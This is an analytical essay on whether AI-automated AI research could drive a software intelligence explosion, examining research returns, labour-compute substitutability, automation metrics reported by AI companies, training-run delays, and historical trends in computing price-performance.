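In the software loop, AI research makes AI systems cheaper or more capable, so the same chips can do more research. Of the proposed mechanisms, this one depends least on transistors. Whether it becomes an intelligence explosion depends on how fast software ideas get harder to find and how much of the research AI can do. Evidence on both is growing, though much of it comes from the companies that build the systems.

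### One turn of the loop

In 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol helped improve the software that runs the company's models for its users. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*, this cut the cost of running them by 20%. The same money then pays for 25% more output. If the saving also applied to OpenAI's research agents (AI systems that carry out tasks largely on their own), the company could use 25% more of them to look for further savings.

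This is a weak turn of the loop, because the model only helped and people still directed the work.

Research can make AI more capable as well as more efficient. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model to a given level, a developer can train an equally capable model with half the compute or a better one with the same compute. The better model may do research that the old one couldn't, which is valuable but harder to quantify than extra copies of the old one.

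Full automation would make the loop much stronger. Chan and colleagues estimate that even the current pace of efficiency gains would then expand the automated workforce 100-fold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Chan and colleagues also cite a finding that the price of a given level of language model performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. At those rates, the price falls 100-fold in between eight months and just over two years, though better hardware caused part of the decline.

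"Software" here covers everything that improves AI without better or more chips:

- Better code gets more work out of each chip, as in the OpenAI example.
- Better algorithms get more out of the same training. The transformer is the best-known case. One of its components, the residual connection, carries information past a layer of the network, and the idea came largely from research on computer vision.
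- Better data includes cleaner text to learn from, and practice tasks on which a program can check the model's answers.
- Better research processes save researchers' time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, describes a team that used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Coding agents now solve so many of these problems that the team has stopped.
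- New paradigms change how models work. Reasoning models, for example, learn by trial and error to work through a problem before they answer.

### How fast software ideas get harder to find

Fully automated research keeps accelerating only if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They measured research effort by the number of papers published in each field, and its results by software efficiency, meaning how much less compute newer software needs to train a system to the same performance. In language models, efficiency has roughly tripled each year.

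For each field, they had only an average rate of software progress, so they assumed that progress had been steady. They then used Bayesian inference, which starts with a broad range of possible values and narrows it to fit the data. Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with language models highest, but the uncertainty is large. The 90% interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21, and those for the other two fields start well below 1, at 0.73 and 0.38.

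A different measure of research effort gives a lower estimate of r. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Ho and Whitfill give compute a weight of two-thirds, roughly its share of the research budget. With that weighting, total research input grew about 3.2-fold a year while software efficiency tripled each year, so r is just under 1. But OpenAI also draws on academic research, which has probably grown more slowly. Including it would reduce the growth in input and so raise r, but the available data are not enough to calculate by how much.

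Chan and colleagues used the estimates based on papers to work out how quickly progress would speed up after full automation. They model software quality, A, and research labour, E, as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where λ measures how much a larger workforce adds and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The ratio λ/β is r. Under full automation, E is proportional to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, which gives an r of about 1.39. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long.

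At that rate, the pace of progress increases tenfold after about 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues assume that the first takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how fast software alone is doubling training efficiency. They round the number of doublings up to nine, which take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

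The weakest part of this calculation is λ. A value of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, although researchers usually duplicate some of each other's work. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic. They think the data can't determine λ and β separately, and hope that their ratio is still about right. But the 17-month figure depends on the difference between λ and β. In the table below, r stays at 1.39 and the first doubling at 4.5 months, and only λ changes.

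| Progress from twice as many researchers | Time until the pace is ten times as fast | Improvement in software by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 times as fast (λ = 1.40) | 17 months | 370-fold |
| Twice as fast (λ = 1) | 23 months | 3,900-fold |
| 1.4 times as fast (λ = 0.5) | 44 months | 15-million-fold |

Progress accelerates in every row, but in the lower rows software has to improve far more before progress is ten times as fast. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note that the compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold in seven years. Another 370-fold improvement therefore seems possible, but a 15-million-fold improvement may not be.

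The result also depends on the starting pace. If software efficiency triples each year, it doubles every 7.6 months, and the calculated time rises from 17 months to 29. But the calculation starts from today's pace, so it omits any immediate speedup from putting millions of artificial researchers to work.

### Reasons to doubt the estimates

Chan and colleagues give several reasons why r could be higher or lower than these estimates. The estimates measure the efficiency of training, but the number of artificial researchers that fit on a set of chips depends on the efficiency of running them, and returns could differ between the two. Counting the researchers in a field is also difficult, because a narrow definition leaves out people whose work helped and a broad one includes people whose work didn't.

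If past software progress depended partly on growing compute, r would be lower on a fixed stock of chips. Other omissions suggest a higher r. Most estimates leave out gains made after an AI model's main training, such as teaching it to use tools. The model behind r also treats greater ability as equivalent to more researchers, although a huge number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius.

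The equation may not hold when progress is this fast. Economists developed it to describe research and productivity that grow by a few percent a year. Ho and Whitfill point out that, with enough researchers, it predicts unlimited progress almost immediately, even though experiments take time and some ideas have to come before others.

Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Companies increasingly have models generate attempts at a problem and learn from the successful ones. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, and much of AI research allows similarly quick tests.

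Ho and Whitfill think researchers would now learn more from experiments than from further analysis of old data. A company could, for example, give teams randomly chosen compute budgets and compare what they discover. But testing ideas at the scale of a leading model would require enough compute to train one, which few organizations have. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested studying instead which tasks AI would have to take over and what stops it from doing them.

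### How much of the research AI already does

AI companies have begun to publish such measurements. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company used Epoch AI's scale from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (no human involvement). At level 4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

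Chan and colleagues report that the share of work at level 4 rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. None of the work reached level 5. In more than 90% of the work, AI at least did large parts of the task under close human direction. Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages, so it measures how people and AI divide the work and is weak evidence of how much faster the work gets done.

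In its *Research acceleration* update (November 2026), OpenAI reports how often its agents complete the tasks that researchers give them. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without help 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their unaided success rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models.

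The company warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so better agents may not account for all of the improvement. According to OpenAI's September report, people also stepped in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in the preceding six months.

These figures mostly concern the engineering work of carrying out research, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* separates from the decisions that guide research. It compared Claude's choices with those of human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that in April 2026 the company's Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. That is a clear improvement on individual decisions, but choosing a research programme is harder than choosing a good next step.

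The most important ideas still come mainly from people. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that the OpenAI researchers who worked on GPT-6 Astra's main training credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two months later, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with a coding agent. One said the main idea was their own but worked well only after the agent suggested a change.

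### Why a share of tasks is not a speed-up

If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would run about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). The real speedup would be smaller, because people have to write the instructions and check the results. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the code. Since the slowest steps limit the whole process, as Thorstad noted, automating the last few tasks speeds up research far more than automating the first ones.

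Measures of output can also overstate how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic's engineers added about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, suggests several reasons why research may not have sped up nearly as much (METR 2026). AI may write longer code for the same purpose. Much of the additional code may be low-value code that nobody would have bothered to write before. Some researchers may also produce code because they enjoy working this way, even when it doesn't help their research.

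Making researchers more productive also doesn't speed up AI progress by the same factor, because research needs compute as well as labour. In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but the company estimated that its research and development as a whole sped up by a factor well below two. In a note, METR guesses that researchers would have to become 3.5 times as productive to double the overall pace. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses about five times, and takes Anthropic's own estimate to imply about 40.

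If overall progress grows as a fixed power of researchers' productivity, making researchers ten times as productive would speed up progress 3.6 times by METR's guess, 2.7 times by Redwood's and 1.5 times by Anthropic's estimate. Better figures for the share of tasks that AI does wouldn't settle this disagreement.

The abilities of new models are a more direct measure of progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into a single score. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index. Epoch AI estimates a gain of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's figure is 17% higher, but this is weak evidence of a speed-up because the two figures come from different versions of the index and cover different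 periods. Compute was also growing, so better software may not explain all of the gain. Still, today's agents can only affect models released later, so the small difference doesn't rule out a larger acceleration already under way.

For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let outside researchers at METR examine confidential information but redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

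### Can the loop sustain itself yet?

Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up without more compute or more human researchers. They list Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) among the studies which estimate that better algorithms alone don't make further progress fast enough for this. A self-sustaining acceleration would have to come from the research that AI does.

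To test whether AI contributes enough, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers. The acceleration is self-sustaining if the product is above 1.

- The return to research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.
- Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the units of the calculation, this number is 6.5.
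- The effect of one more point on research productivity is largely unknown.

The unknown number, the increase in research per point, therefore has to be at least 1 / 6.5, or about 15%. At that rate, the 4.5 points from one doubling of efficiency roughly double the amount of research, which is just enough to keep the next doubling from taking longer.

One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had found no clear benefit from AI for engineers. If researchers have since become four times as productive, as the Anthropic survey suggests, each point raised their productivity by about 9%. To meet the threshold, they would have had to become about ten times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think that even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and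 conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself.

This conclusion is sensitive to the return to research. Chan and colleagues' r of 1.39 lowers the threshold to 11%. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that AI software as a whole improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still triples each year, that implies a return of about 2.1 and a threshold of about 7%, below the survey's 9%. The effect of each point is probably also growing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. "Not yet" is a reasonable reading of the data, but the margin may be small.

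Even if r is above 1, the loop may not yet be able to sustain itself. Chan and colleagues assume full automation in their calculation, so the whole research workforce grows as software improves. At present, better software expands only part of the workforce.

AI could take over AI research without tripling its pace, so forecasts of automation and forecasts of acceleration can reasonably differ. In August 2025, the median expert in a small study gave a 20% chance that effective compute, which combines hardware with software efficiency, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median among forecasters with strong track records was 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

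### Tasks that resist automation

AI still fails at some research tasks. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 Astra fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. OpenAI's researchers also say that agents lack "research taste", the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and to become the main limits on progress.

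Cunningham and colleagues show how this could produce a growth spurt that then fades. Suppose that training a model has two parts that use equal amounts of compute. If AI makes one part 100 times as efficient and can't improve the other, training becomes only 1.98 times as efficient. Some improvements also have low limits. For example, if a program uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed. AI will probably help most where checking results takes little compute, as with code for running models, and less with new architectures, which take a lot of compute to test.

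Chan and colleagues reply that hard tasks need not prevent an explosion if AI takes them over quickly enough. They cite an economic model by Tom Davidson and others in which fast enough automation leads to explosive growth despite such bottlenecks. The support is indirect, because the model includes hardware research as well as software, and nobody has good data on which tasks will stay difficult.

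The reply also relies on the speed of recent progress. The length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person, doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If this continues, by mid-2028 AI will complete projects that take a person several months. But the trend mostly reflects tasks with a clear test of success, so it is weaker evidence about research taste, where people often disagree and may wait months to find out who was right.

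### Training runs that take months

The main training run of a leading model can take three months or more. If an improvement works only in a newly trained model, extra researchers can't put it to use any sooner. This is a serious problem for Chan and colleagues' 17-month estimate, because every doubling from the third on is shorter than a three-month training run. The first three of the nine doublings take 4.5, 3.4 and 2.6 months, and the last takes about two weeks.

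Most of the acceleration would therefore have to come from improvements that don't need a full new training run, or from shorter runs. Both are possible to some extent. Better code for running a model helps as soon as engineers install it, and developers can keep improving a finished model with additional training. More efficient training also shortens runs. After a 370-fold gain in efficiency, a run that now takes three months would take about six hours.

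But a developer who uses the whole gain to shorten the training run gets the same model sooner, not a better one. Developers have to divide each gain between shorter runs and more capable models, so training runs would slow the loop even if they kept getting shorter. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that there is no direct evidence on how much training runs would slow the loop. If the time between generations stopped shrinking, growth would become the fast but steady exponential that Ord describes.

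### What slower chips change

The software loop doesn't depend on smaller transistors. Even at its old pace, Moore's law would add fairly little to current AI progress. Doubling every two years means growing 41% a year, while the efficiency of AI algorithms roughly triples each year. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year, mostly because companies bought more chips.

Slower chip progress does make software research more valuable compared with waiting for better hardware. The 20% cut in OpenAI's running costs was worth less than eight months of Moore's law at its old pace. If chip density took twelve years to double, as the gain from TSMC's latest step would imply, the same cut would be worth almost four years.

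Slower hardware progress strengthens the incentive to work on software, but probably not by much for companies that already spend billions of dollars a year on compute. A stronger incentive may also bring in more researchers without changing r. The slowdown could still weaken the feedback loop if software research needs ever more compute for experiments, because additional compute would cost more than under the old trend.

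## Whether the software loop needs ever more compute

An artificial researcher can propose an idea in minutes, but often has to train a model to find out whether it works. Training takes chips, and in the software loop the number of chips is fixed. Millions of artificial researchers might therefore spend most of their time waiting for results. This is the most direct way slower hardware progress could stop a software-driven explosion. How serious this is depends on how well more thought can make up for missing experiments, and on whether experiments have to grow along with the leading models.

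### What the experiments are for

AI companies use most of their research and development compute for experiments at various scales, generating text to train on, and training models they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which only about 10% went to the final training runs of its released models. The shares at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, were about 23% and 12%. Many of the experiments are rehearsals for an expensive final run, and according to Epoch AI these rehearsals are often called "derisking runs".

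Small experiments can give the wrong answer about how to train large models. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues measured how language models improve as developers add parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) or training text. They concluded that parameters should grow much faster than text. Two years later, another team found that both should grow at the same rate. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers had meanwhile trained several early language models on too little text. Later work traced the disagreement to choices that mainly distort results for small models, such as which parameters to count.

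Some ideas work differently at different model sizes. A change that halves the compute needed to train any model will show up in a small test, but one whose benefit grows with size may look worthless there. Josephson, an AI researcher, sees this as a crux of the debate about a software intelligence explosion. If the most important ideas can be shown to work only in large models, finding them will take more compute, however many researchers there are.

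### How well labour can replace compute

Economists describe how easily one input replaces another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. Let L be research labour, from people or AI, and K the compute available for experiments. With equal weights on both, the standard formula for the research effort F that they produce together is

F = (½ L^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ K^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 1 this formula breaks down, and its limit, the square root of L × K, takes its place.

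Suppose labour and compute both start at 1, and AI then multiplies labour by 1,000 while compute stays the same. At σ = 0.5, both inner exponents are −1, so F = 1 / (0.0005 + 0.5), or about 2. At σ = 1, F is the square root of 1,000, or about 32. At σ = 2, F is (½ × √1,000 + ½)², or about 266.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
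|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |

When the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is below 1, the two are complements and the scarcer one puts a ceiling on research effort; above 1, they are substitutes and there is no ceiling. Early experience is a poor guide to the elasticity because its effect is small at first. With ten times the labour (the first column of results), research effort differs by a factor of less than two and a half between the top and bottom rows. With a thousand times the labour, it differs by a factor of more than 100.

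Software progress could speed up dramatically even if there is a ceiling. The second row matches a case in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers speeds up software progress only about 30-fold. At that pace, each month would bring two and a half years' worth of progress, but progress couldn't accelerate any further.

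### Two answers from the same data

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate the elasticity σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It assumes that each company buys the cheapest mix of labour and compute for the research it wants to do. Under this assumption, σ is the percentage by which companies increase their compute per employee when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, so a 2% increase would mean that σ is 2. The paper uses 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

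In the baseline model, σ is 2.58, so labour and compute are strong substitutes. As compute got cheaper, the companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose.

The alternative model uses the number of experiments as an input instead of raw compute, and each experiment has to be about as large as the training run of a leading AI model. Those runs grew so quickly that the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as buyers do when they can't replace something that has become more expensive. The estimated elasticity, σ, is −0.10 under this model. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

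The two results have opposite implications for the software loop:

- If σ is above 1, labour can take over as the main source of progress, and the loop accelerates when r is above 1, as in the earlier calculations.
- If σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1 divided by labour's weight. With the two-thirds weight for compute in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, the threshold is 3, well above that study's central estimates of r.
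- If σ is below 1, the loop keeps accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case a constant number of human researchers could already produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The data are too weak to choose between the models. Companies rarely disclose how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one-third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Denain and Wu later estimated that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research and development as on final training runs that year, though the two figures may rest on different definitions of research. Both models' estimates could be wrong if the true ratio changed over time, although a constant error would not matter, because the method uses only changes. The alternative model is especially vulnerable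 because, with a fixed ratio, the number of full-size experiments never changes in the data.

The other inputs are rough as well. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the baseline estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold. With equal weights, that value would cap research effort at more than 300 times its starting level. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

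History gives some support to the baseline model. Compute per researcher has grown by orders of magnitude. If compute and researchers were strong complements, a shortage of researchers should by now have made most of the extra compute useless. This argument is weaker against the alternative model, because leading AI models grew too, so the number of full-size experiments per researcher changed much less.

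### How much past progress needed large scale

According to an influential estimate, better algorithms made the training of language models about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They replaced modern components of a small transformer with older ones and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform equally well. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

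Together, the tested improvements made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the kind of network that transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Including published estimates for better data and other changes the team didn't test raises the total to about 76, which is still almost 300 times too small.

Most of the missing progress seems to appear only at large scale. When Gundlach and colleagues trained models of different sizes, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as they raised the level of performance that both had to reach. They then extended the trend to the compute of leading models in 2023:

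| Source of the gain | Increase in efficiency at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with transformers | 352× |
| Correcting the balance between parameters and text | 3.7× |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6× |
| All together | about 3,360× |

The first two rows depend on the scale of training, and they make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. For small training runs of 10^16 operations, a decade of better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's law at its old pace. Software progress has been much faster than hardware progress mainly for developers who could afford very large training runs.

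Growth in compute therefore produced some of what looks like progress in software. The compute used to train notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a modern transformer's efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63% a year even without new inventions, because its advantage increases with scale. The gain would be about 27% a year if compute only doubled annually, and zero if compute stopped growing. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, whether from energy, chip supply or regulation, could slow algorithmic progress substantially.

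Software progress could continue on fixed hardware, because the size of these gains depends on how much compute a developer has, not on how fast that amount is growing. A company with today's chips would keep the full benefit of the transformer, and a new design that suited large models would bring its whole gain at once. But old inventions would no longer become more valuable every year, so all further progress would have to come from new ones. Researchers would also have to test new designs at a scale where their advantage is visible. On fixed hardware, r could therefore be lower than estimates based on past data.

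The 352-fold figure is the least certain part of this account. The largest transformers in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so applying the results to the leading models of 2023 requires an enormous extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that more careful tuning might have made large LSTMs look better, which would shrink the gap between them and transformers. The study ends in 2023 and leaves out reasoning models, which, by another estimate, bring a benefit equivalent to ten times as much training compute.

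### Getting more out of each experiment

Researchers can test some ideas at less than full size. If a company can learn what it needs from experiments a thousandth as large as its final run, it can run a thousand times as many with the same compute. Whitfill and Wu include this factor in their alternative model and show that, if it stays constant, the conditions for an explosion don't change. To change them, the factor would have to keep growing as AI improves, so a one-time saving in compute wouldn't be enough to overcome the bottleneck.

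Lourie and colleagues found that small experiments are more informative than commonly thought, provided that researchers tune them thoroughly. Tuning means trying different settings for the training process, such as how strongly the model adjusts after each batch of text. When the team tried only 4 combinations of settings at each model size, they found no regular relationship between size and performance. When they tried 256, a curve based on models of 4 to 34 million parameters also fitted a model of 268 million. Larger models are easier to tune, with 28.1% of random settings coming close to the best result at 134 million parameters, compared with 7.9% at 4 million. Thorough searches are still practical for small models, because one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

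The team tested its method on where to place a transformer's normalization layers, which keep the numbers passing through the network within a manageable range. That question had once occupied the field for nearly three years. Small experiments pointed to the answer the field had eventually reached, using about as much compute as a handful of billion-parameter training runs. But the team already knew that answer, and one way of fitting the curves predicted that the losing design would overtake the winner in models larger than anyone had tested. Estimates that agreed closely near the data differed widely when extrapolated. The method also doesn't cover research on better training data, an important source of software progress.

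Choosing better experiments is a more promising reply, because AI is improving at it quickly. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had AI models and 24 human experts direct research on eight tasks, such as selecting training data. Each attempt could use one Nvidia H100 chip for 40 hours. The participants only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did the practical work for everyone. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the best expert on each task (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of the final results has doubled only about every 15 months.

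Skill at choosing experiments acts like extra compute, so it could ease the bottleneck even if labour and experiments are strict complements. Jaffe and Sherburn added it to Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, which had found that AI progress can't yet sustain its own acceleration. If AI directed all experiments and no research money went to people, the loop would sustain itself over most of the plausible range. If people still received a third of the money, the loop would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. The calculation assumes that AI gets better at choosing experiments on leading models as fast as it does on these small tasks.

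That assumption is generous because each task came with a quick and reliable score, which frontier research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, although the sample was too small to rule out chance. They also measured experiments run one after another, so doubling efficiency means finishing in half the time, not needing half as many chips.

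None of the 540 classified AI submissions contained a newly invented component, but neither did the human submissions, so the tasks may not have called for invention. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) examines a separate skill, choosing which problems to work on. Experienced researchers compared pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and Claude Fable 5 agreed with their preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% for guessing.

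The gains from choosing experiments better are also limited. If nine out of ten experiments now waste compute, perfect choices would make research ten times as efficient, with no further gains possible from choosing. The limit may be far away, because one well-chosen experiment can replace a series of poor ones, but nobody has measured how far.

More efficient training also reduces the compute needed for experiments, which helps researchers answer any question about a model of a given ability. But it doesn't increase the number of full-size experiments if developers use the same efficiency gains to improve their leading models, because full-size experiments then have to match those better models.

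Some ideas, such as faster code for running a model, need hardly any experiments. Theory can also help. A mathematical analysis in 2020 largely settled the dispute about normalization layers. A researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from descriptions and earlier results. The best models closed about half the gap between the error from guessing that the score would stay the same and the smallest error that random variation allows. At the current rate, future models would close 90% of the gap by late 2030. Even then, the predictions would be most reliable for experiments that resemble earlier ones and least reliable for radically new designs.

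Extra compute also does little for an AI that is bad at research. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), OpenAI's Codex agent repeated eight research projects on much faster chips. An automated reviewer's average score for the resulting papers fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. The paper concludes that the agent was limited by its ability to design experiments, not by compute. This is weak evidence about the software loop once AI is good at research, because the shortage of compute would begin once that weakness was gone.

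### What would settle the question

A randomized trial like the one in the previous section could measure the elasticity directly only if it varied labour as well as compute. Cunningham and colleagues propose such a trial but note that it would be expensive. As cheaper options, they suggest using AI agents as the labour, or asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

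Doubling an input would probably not be enough to measure the elasticity. With the formula above, doubling labour raises research effort by 33% at an elasticity of 0.5, by 41% at 1 and by 46% at 2. No manager could tell these apart, and a trial would need a great many teams to detect the difference. With 100 times the labour, research effort rises 2-fold, 10-fold and 30-fold at the same three elasticities. Hiring that many people is not feasible, but AI companies could run the experiment with agents.

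The agents' work also has to carry over to larger AI models, the point on which Whitfill and Wu's two models differ. A company could test this by having the agents look for improvements using a fixed budget for experiments, then applying them to training runs of several sizes, each ten times as large as the last. If the gains held up at every size, small experiments would be enough and fixed hardware would be a weaker constraint. If the agents needed ten times the budget to find equally good improvements for a model ten times as large, Whitfill and Wu's alternative model would be close to the truth. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data available that a software-driven explosion would be impossible in that case.

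AI companies already have some of the evidence. Artificial researchers run on the same chips as experiments, so every company that uses them must divide its compute between the two. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If companies published how they divide their compute and how much progress results, outsiders could estimate the elasticity without relying on headcounts and job advertisements. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring such reports.

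## Better and more chips without smaller transistors

A shortage of compute for experiments would matter much less if chips kept improving by other means, or if factories made far more of them. Engineers can stack transistors, shorten the distance data travels, or replace silicon electronics with something else, and AI could do much of that work. Long before AI could help, some writers argued that computing would keep improving after Moore's law ended, because a new computing technology takes over whenever an old one stops improving.

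### Kurzweil's succession of technologies

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, compared a century of computing devices by how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, and found exponential growth that began long before the integrated circuit. Kurzweil (2002), in *The future of accelerating intelligence*, described Moore's law as the fifth technology to sustain this growth, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could make them no smaller, and transistors then replaced them. In this account, a stall helps bring about the next technology by putting pressure on researchers to find one.

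Kurzweil also thought the growth was speeding up. By his figures, computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. If that pattern continued, the end of Moore's law would be one more switch from one computing technology to the next on the way to an explosion.

How much the series proves depends partly on which machines it includes. Kurzweil chose 49 "famous" devices, and a machine often becomes famous because it is ahead of its time. If the early data mix good and mediocre machines while the later data include only the best, the curve gets steeper even if progress didn't accelerate. Picking the best machines of every period wouldn't distort the growth rate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, reports in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information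 technology* that it couldn't find the data behind a later version of the chart.

The choice of vertical axis matters as well. Price-performance is a reasonable measure, since most buyers care how much computing they get for their money, but there are several ways to count a calculation. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* reports that simple instructions per dollar have grown tenfold about every five years since the 1940s, and calculations with decimal fractions only about every 7.7 years. Over seventy years, the faster rate produces about 80,000 times as much growth as the slower one.

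The economist William Nordhaus found much less smooth progress. *The Progress of Computing* (2002) estimates that computing became perhaps ten times as efficient in the century before the Second World War, or one doubling every 30 years, and then improved far faster. His later study, *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, also finds a major break around the war. AI Impacts puts the growth in Nordhaus's data since 1940 at 55% a year, or one doubling every 19 months.

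Nordhaus's break supports the succession argument by showing that a new technology can move computing to a lasting, much faster rate of growth, which is one way an explosion could happen. But the break happened only once, and mechanical calculation had improved slowly for a century beforehand without prompting a quick replacement, which counts against the argument.

The recent data don't show the acceleration that Kurzweil described. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* extends his chart to 2023 and says the trend has continued essentially unabated. However, the price-performance of Nvidia's data-centre chips grew by 41% a year, or about 490-fold over the eighteen years of data. Doubling every year would have increased it about 262,000-fold.

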